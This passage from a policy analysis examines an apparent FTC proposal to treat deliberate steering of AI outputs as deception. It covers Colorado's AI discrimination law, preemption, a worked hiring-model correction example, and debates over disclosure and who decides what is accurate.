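The commission also has little evidence that companies are steering their models in this way. According to Sayyed, its main source for the claim that companies secretly train models to distort facts is one Fox News story about an Anthropic employee's remarks. The hiring experiments are better evidence that post-training can make a model favor certain groups, but they did not show intent, and the commission's theory covers only deliberate steering. Sayyed suggests that the commission use its power to demand information from companies to find out what they do.

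### Colorado's law

The only state AI law the commission names is Colorado's. The original version, passed in 2024, covered systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care and similar matters. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of traits such as race, sex, age or disability. Businesses also had to assess the effects of their systems, tell people when AI was helping to decide about them, and let them appeal against unfavourable decisions. The law mostly did not cover chatbots that only answered questions.

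Colorado postponed the law and then replaced most of it before it took effect. The revised act became law on May 14, 2026, seven weeks before the FTC released its proposal. Legislators dropped the general duty to prevent discrimination and relied more on disclosure. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, described the law the commission was targeting as already repealed. But the commission objects to the revised version too. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, explains that developers could still be liable when a customer's use of their system leads to discrimination. The commission thinks this could push them to alter their models' output.

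No company had to change a model to comply with the 2024 law, and the Lawyers' Committee notes that the revised version had not taken effect by the end of July. The commission cites no case of a company misleading a user while trying to comply with either version. Companies may have changed their models in anticipation, but that is unproven, as is the same claim conservatives made about Biden's guidance.

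The FTC (2026) announced that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal rules, meaning that federal law overrides it even though Congress never said so. Sayyed makes a good argument that a company can comply with both laws. If it obeys Colorado's law and tells its users that it does, nobody is deceived, and the commission itself accepts that disclosure can prevent deception. Steptoe suggests much the same approach to its clients.

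The ACLU (2026) adds that courts decide such conflicts by examining the particular laws rather than simply accepting an agency's opinion. The commission is right on the narrower point that a company that deceives its customers cannot defend itself by saying it was obeying a state law, and Sayyed and the three digital rights groups also accept this.

### A corrected ranking of job applicants

The commission worries that a law against unequal results will make models less accurate. Civil rights groups reply that biased systems are often already inaccurate. Each side is right in some cases.

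An employer asks a model to rank applicants by their chance of succeeding in a job. The developer checks the model against past hires and finds that, among those it had given a 60% chance, 60% of the men succeeded but 75% of the women did. The model has been underrating women, perhaps because it penalises gaps in employment that make little difference to the work.

The employer is now choosing between a man rated at 65% and a woman rated at 60%. It would pick the man, although the woman is probably the better choice. If the developer corrects the error, her rating rises to about 75%, above his. The employer asked who was most likely to succeed, and the correction makes the answer more accurate, even if the developer made it only because it feared a lawsuit in Colorado. If motives are irrelevant, as the commission says, a bad motive does not make an accurate answer deceptive.

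Now suppose that men and women with the same rating succeed equally often, but the model's top ten contains only three women. The developer raises women's ratings until the top ten contains five. A woman whose true chance of success is 60% is now rated at 68%, above a man rated at 65%. The employer unknowingly gets a less accurate prediction than it asked for. If the developer sold the ranking as a forecast of performance, the commission would have a good case for deception without relying on a theory about what the whole industry has promised.

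A developer may not know which situation it is in, because it can see job performance only for people who were hired. Women who were hired despite a low rating may have had strengths the model didn't account for, such as an excellent interview, which would make the error look larger than it is. Adding points to every woman's score could break the 1991 federal ban on adjusting test scores by sex, even if it improved the predictions. The developer would be safer removing the penalty for employment gaps.

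Accuracy also depends on what the model is supposed to predict. The ACLU cites a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because men pursued jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Its recommendations may have accurately predicted who would apply, but they were not an accurate guide to who could do the job. Correcting the algorithm could therefore count as either steering or improving accuracy, depending on what LinkedIn had told employers the recommendations meant.

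The Lawyers' Committee concludes from the proposal that a company could be guilty of deception for fixing a tenant-screening system that approves White applicants and rejects similar Black ones. The commission did not say this, and a system that treats equally reliable tenants differently is making mistakes. The ACLU notes that in the same month as the proposal, the commission announced a settlement with a tenant-screening company over inaccurate reports. But the commission did list avoiding disparate impact among its examples of steering, without separating corrections that improve a prediction from those that worsen it, so a cautious company might abandon both.

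### Who would judge what is accurate?

An employer can eventually check a ranking of job applicants against how those people performed, but many political questions have no outcome to check an answer against. The three digital rights groups argue that there is no unaltered version of a chatbot for steering to depart from, because every chatbot needs post-training and all post-training involves choices. They think accuracy has a clear meaning for a program that diagnoses disease, a less clear one for a program that evaluates job applications, and none for the overall behaviour of a language model.

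Even so, the groups acknowledge that individual statements can be right or wrong. A developer who trained a model to give a false crime figure would have distorted a fact, whatever the reason. Sayyed would limit the theory to things a court can verify, such as whether a model used the sources it was supposed to use, and exclude the viewpoint and persuasiveness of essays and advice. This limit would protect users from some concealed manipulation but miss much of the slant that conservatives complain about.

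The groups mainly object that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". They compare the proposal to an agency telling newspapers that, because they have promised readers the truth, they must change their editorial practices or print a prominent disclaimer. A later commission could use the same power against what chatbots say about climate science or vaccines. The newspaper comparison is fair to the extent that a developer's choices count as editorial. The reasoning in *Moody v. NetChoice* suggests that they do but does not settle the question.

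Some of the opposition comes from the free-market right. The R Street Institute, a think tank, shares the commission's worry about state laws. In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), it cites a count of more than 1,800 pending AI-related bills, most of them in the states. It argues that companies generally cannot build fifty versions of a model, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rule for everyone. But it wants Congress to solve that problem and rejects "algorithmic speech policing" by the commission.

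Sayyed thinks the commission has weakened its constitutional position by being selective. Its examples of improper aims include "equity", the correction of historical injustices and "left-wing ideology". It exempts refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect, and limits imposed for cybersecurity, even though a user whose request is blocked for security reasons has also been steered away from what she wanted.

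The commission could reply that people expect a chatbot to refuse to write malware, which is plausible. But the ACLU argues that people also expect hiring software to obey anti-discrimination law. To exempt refusing malware requests but condemn efforts to prevent discrimination, the commission would need evidence that users see the two differently.

### Disclosure as a remedy

Disclosure has the widest support of any part of the proposal, though people disagree about what companies should disclose. The commission wants a clear and persistent notice that a model puts certain objectives ahead of what users ask for or expect. Companies could not bury the notice in the terms of service, and they would have to make it more prominent the more the model departs from users' expectations. Steptoe finds little guidance on what notice would be enough.

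The wording of a required disclosure could be a serious problem. If a developer believed its corrections made its chatbot more accurate, announcing that the chatbot puts "equity" above accuracy would mean saying something it considered false. Sayyed and the digital rights groups both see a First Amendment problem with compelling such a statement.

The groups suggest more neutral options. Companies could publish a model card (a short standard summary of a model's technical details) or a chatbot's standing instructions. In a 2026 study the groups cite, 89% of participants supported at least some disclosure of these instructions. The instructions already exist in writing, so a company would not have to describe its own politics. The groups think test scores are not yet reliable enough to be compulsory.

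Disclosing a chatbot's standing instructions would reveal some kinds of steering, but not a slant that came from post-training or the original training text. Users would learn more about post-training from the guidelines a developer gives its human raters. OpenAI already publishes the Model Spec, a detailed document on how its models should behave, but most ChatGPT users have probably never read it. The commission has not made clear whether it would accept the document as disclosure or dismiss it as fine print.

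The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, supports the commission's aim but thinks it has overlooked foreign governments. State-controlled media publish large amounts of free text, which AI models learn from and cite. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the FDD asks the commission to make companies tell users when an answer relies heavily on sources controlled by hostile states. It cites research in which models gave more favourable coverage to countries with little press freedom.

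This is a real gap, but it does not fit the commission's theory well, because the developer usually has not chosen the slant. A company can label a web page its chatbot has just looked up, but it cannot easily trace an answer to particular training documents. Somebody would also have to decide which states are hostile. The FDD's examples of governments that try to influence AI models include China, Iran and Russia, but also Qatar and Turkey, which is a NATO member.

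### What the commission has done since

The comment period closed on July 31, 2026, and the commission does not seem to have issued a final statement. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has criticised AI companies on other grounds. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that he doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so they can agree to limit AI development.

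A final statement would explain how the commission reads the law, but it would not bind companies or override state rules. To create a binding rule, the commission would have to hold hearings and build a record of evidence. It could also test its theory by suing a company, in which case the court would interpret Section 5 for itself.

Companies might change their models anyway, because the FTC can investigate them, demand their documents and take them to court. NIST had none of these powers when it published its advice on bias. The digital rights groups warn that a vague standard backed by the FTC's powers invites the same jawboning that conservatives accused Biden's officials of. A developer that cannot tell which aims the commission considers ideological has an incentive to drop anything an official might call "equity", including the correction that gave the employer a better ranking.
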